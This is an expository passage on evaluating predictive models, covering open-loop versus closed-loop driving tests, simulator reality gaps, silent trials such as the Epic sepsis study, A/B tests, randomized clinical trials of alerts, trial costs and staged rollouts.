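| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rules, with short simulations) | 42 | 92 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 77 |
| The human driver's recorded route | 100 | 80 |

The planners that best predicted the human's route in the open-loop test were the worst at driving. PDM-Open got the highest open-loop score of any planner, although it had no information about other traffic. IDM, a simple set of rules more than twenty years old, sometimes chose a different lane from the human, which lowered its open-loop score but did not make its driving worse.

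PDM-Closed's higher closed-loop score does not necessarily make it a better driver than a person. The human's own route scored only 80, partly because the simulator's steering controller sometimes drifted off it. Dauner and colleagues also gave PDM-Closed a way of rating its options that closely resembles the simulator's scoring.

Newer open-loop tests are more informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems given both kinds of test. For seven systems, distance from the human's route was still a poor guide to closed-loop driving. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, though its own figures give −0.14, and with seven systems neither differs reliably from zero. Eight systems had also been tested on NAVSIM, which checks whether the planned route would hit anything, leave the road or make too little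 progress. A crash makes the score zero, however closely the rest of the route matches the human's. The NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving.

That is encouraging, but only eight systems were compared, and some ranked differently in the two tests. SafeDrive came third in the open-loop test and fifth in the closed-loop one. Its designers had made it very cautious, and it lost points in the closed-loop test for driving too slowly. NAVSIM also covers only four seconds of driving at a time, and the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore treats such scores as proxy evidence and recommends at least one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that no open-loop test can measure certain abilities, including a system's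 ability to recover from its own mistakes.

### What a simulator inherits

A closed-loop test in a simulator lets a model act without endangering anyone, but the simulator's builders have to decide how the simulated world responds. In nuPlan, the other cars can either follow their recorded paths regardless of what the planner does, which Dauner and colleagues say makes them far too aggressive, or obey simple rules, which makes them too passive. The recordings don't show how those drivers would have responded to a car that drove differently.

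*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. The review describes how a simulator that is less demanding than real driving can miss faults in the car and create false confidence, while one that introduces its own problems causes false alarms that waste engineers' time. It cites cases in which different simulators gave different results for the same driving system. Most of the studies tried to reduce the gap, but only 61 measured it in more than one way, such as by comparing both the sensor data and the car's behavior. More realistic simulated images don't prove that the car will pass or fail the same tests on a real road.

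Some developers now use a learned world model as the simulator. Such a model is unreliable where its training records have gaps, and it tends to ignore actions that never varied in those records. Wu and colleagues describe two such systems for robots, WorldGym and WorldEval, whose developers checked whether policies ranked the same way in simulation as in real trials. Agreement on those policies may not extend to a new policy that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a mistake in the simulator. Wu and colleagues also warn that simulators can show failed actions as plausible successes. For example, if nearly every recorded attempt to lift a cup succeeded, a world model may show the cup rising even when the gripper misses it.

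Simulation is still useful despite these problems. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated driving tests, pairs each unusual situation with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, so that engineers can trace a failure to the one thing that changed. Nobody could arrange this on a public road. Its designers do not claim that the results carry over directly to real driving. A failure in simulation gives engineers something specific to check, but a pass may not hold on the road if the simulator's builders made wrong assumptions.

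### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on real cases without affecting the decisions. Its makers store its outputs and compare them with what people did and what happened next. In 2016, Tesla described a "shadow mode" in which driving software works out what it would do while a person drives. Hospitals do the same with risk scores that doctors can't see, and paper trading is a silent trial of a trading rule.

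Such trials catch faults that may not show up in old data, such as a test result that reaches the computer too late to be useful, or a change in the kind of patient who arrives. Oreskes remarks that scientists have checked few of their models against later events, and that most of those they checked had failed. Groundwater models, for instance, typically failed because people changed how much they pumped or irrigated, which scientists could find out without anyone acting on the models.

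This kind of check can be enough to reject a model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores of a widely used sepsis warning system with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays. The system's maker, Epic, had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the system would have flagged 18% of stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

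Passing a silent trial, in which doctors don't see the model's scores, is weaker evidence. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom are in danger, and doctors notice and save 30 of the 40 on their own. The records will show 10 bad outcomes and 90 apparent false alarms. They won't show whether an alert would have saved any of the 10, whether busy doctors would have read it, or whether alerts would have led doctors to treat the other patients needlessly.

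A silent trial of self-driving software is an open-loop test in real traffic. It supplies new situations every day, but only those the human driver gets into. If the software would have braked and the driver didn't, nobody learns whether the car behind would have stopped in time.

### What trials by action add

Testing a change by acting is easier for a website than for a hospital. In an A/B test, a company shows a random half of its visitors the new version of a page and the rest the old one. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) calls this the gold standard for comparing decision systems, and adds reweighting to get more precise results from the same number of visitors when the two versions behave alike.

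Ronny Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas they tested improved what they were meant to improve. Kohavi later put the share at 10 to 20% for the search engines Google and Bing. People had thought each idea good enough to build, so these results are strong evidence against trusting expert opinion alone. They are weaker evidence against trusting predictive models, because many of the ideas were design changes that no model had assessed.

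In 2019, Lucas Bernardi and colleagues at the travel website Booking.com compared each new model's gain in accuracy over the old one with its gain in business results, measured in a randomized test. The correlation was about −0.1, so the gain in accuracy was almost useless for predicting the gain in business results. One explanation they offered is that a model can get better at predicting clicks without helping anyone choose a hotel. They looked only at models that had succeeded, so accuracy may still be useful for rejecting bad ones.

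A trial by action can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. A fault at Bing once gave some users very poor search results, yet it looked like an improvement by two measures. Those users made over 10% more searches because they had to search again, and revenue per user rose by over 30% because they clicked on more advertisements.

In medicine, a trial can show whether an accurate prediction helps patients. In 2018 Feras Hatib and colleagues described a program that reads the pressure wave in a patient's artery during surgery and warns that blood pressure will soon fall too low. Its predictions fifteen minutes ahead had an AUC of 0.95, though critics later argued that the way Hatib's group chose the test cases had inflated its accuracy. Two groups published randomized trials of the program in 2020. Marije Wijnberge and colleagues studied 68 people and found much less low blood pressure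 among patients whose doctors had the warnings, but Kamal Maheshwari and colleagues found no benefit in a trial of 214.

In Maheshwari's trial, staff gave no treatment after about half of the warnings. The researchers suggested that the warnings came too late, the instructions were too complicated, or staff ignored the warnings. A silent trial could not have revealed this, because staff do not see the warnings in one. The two results also show why a hospital should be careful about relying on a trial done elsewhere, where people may respond differently to the same model.

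Trials can also confirm that a model helps and measure by how much. Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues (2021) tested a program that checks electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for signs of a weak heart. In their trial of 22,641 patients, doctors who could see the program's results diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% for the other doctors. Nobody could have calculated that difference of five diagnoses per 1,000 patients from the program's accuracy alone.

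### What a trial costs

Some trials would take too long. Roughly 0.75 people die per 100 million km driven on American roads. If driverless cars had the same death rate, λ, the chance of their covering d km without a death would be e^(−λd), which falls to 5% when λd is about 3. A company would therefore need about 400 million km without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 km an hour would need more than eleven years to cover that distance. Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise mention hundreds of millions of kilometres, and add that each change to the software may require new evidence.

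Road tests expose other people to the failures that the tests are meant to find. Unlike patients in a drug trial, pedestrians can't refuse to take part. In October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise then changed the software in all 950 of its cars. Engineers could have rehearsed this accident safely in a simulator, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

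Withholding a model can also cause harm. If a warning system would save one patient in 200, withholding it from 10,000 patients in a trial would lead to 50 avoidable deaths. But the hospital doesn't know before the trial whether the system would save lives, and it might instead cause deaths by distracting staff. The case for a trial is therefore strongest when people are unsure whether the model helps and can reverse the decision to use it. It is weakest when one failure would be a disaster, because the trial could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

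### Releasing in stages

The usual compromise is to let a model act gradually. Its makers test it on old records and in simulators, run it on live cases without using its predictions, and then let it act for a few users under close supervision. They extend it to more people or withdraw it depending on the results.

Early tests help decide which policies to try live. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) uses them to screen rules for setting minimum prices in advertising auctions. If only a few old cases resemble what a new rule would do, the company may still choose it for a live trial but should not launch it on that evidence. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) describes using old A/B tests to pick the most promising policy and give it a head start, so that it makes fewer mistakes on its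 first real users.

Small stages limit the damage from a fault but may not reveal it. If a model seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of showing no harm. A second stage of 10,000 still has about a 37% chance of showing none. Using the model on a million patients from the start would be expected to harm about 100 of them. So the makers need to keep monitoring the model after each stage, and much of the evidence on rare harms will come from ordinary use. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public one city at a time. By July 2025 its cars had covered 100 million miles (160 million km) without a driver, most of them after the service first opened to the public.

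Some effects appear only at full scale, such as the price swings caused by many funds adopting the same risk limit. In that case, a small first stage would look safe however long it lasted.

A staged release also needs a fair comparison. If a hospital gives a model to its most eager doctors first and their patients do well, the doctors may be the reason. The hospital can avoid this problem by choosing at random which wards get the model first, then comparing their patients with those in the wards still waiting. This makes the staged release a randomized trial, and every ward still gets the model in the end if it works.
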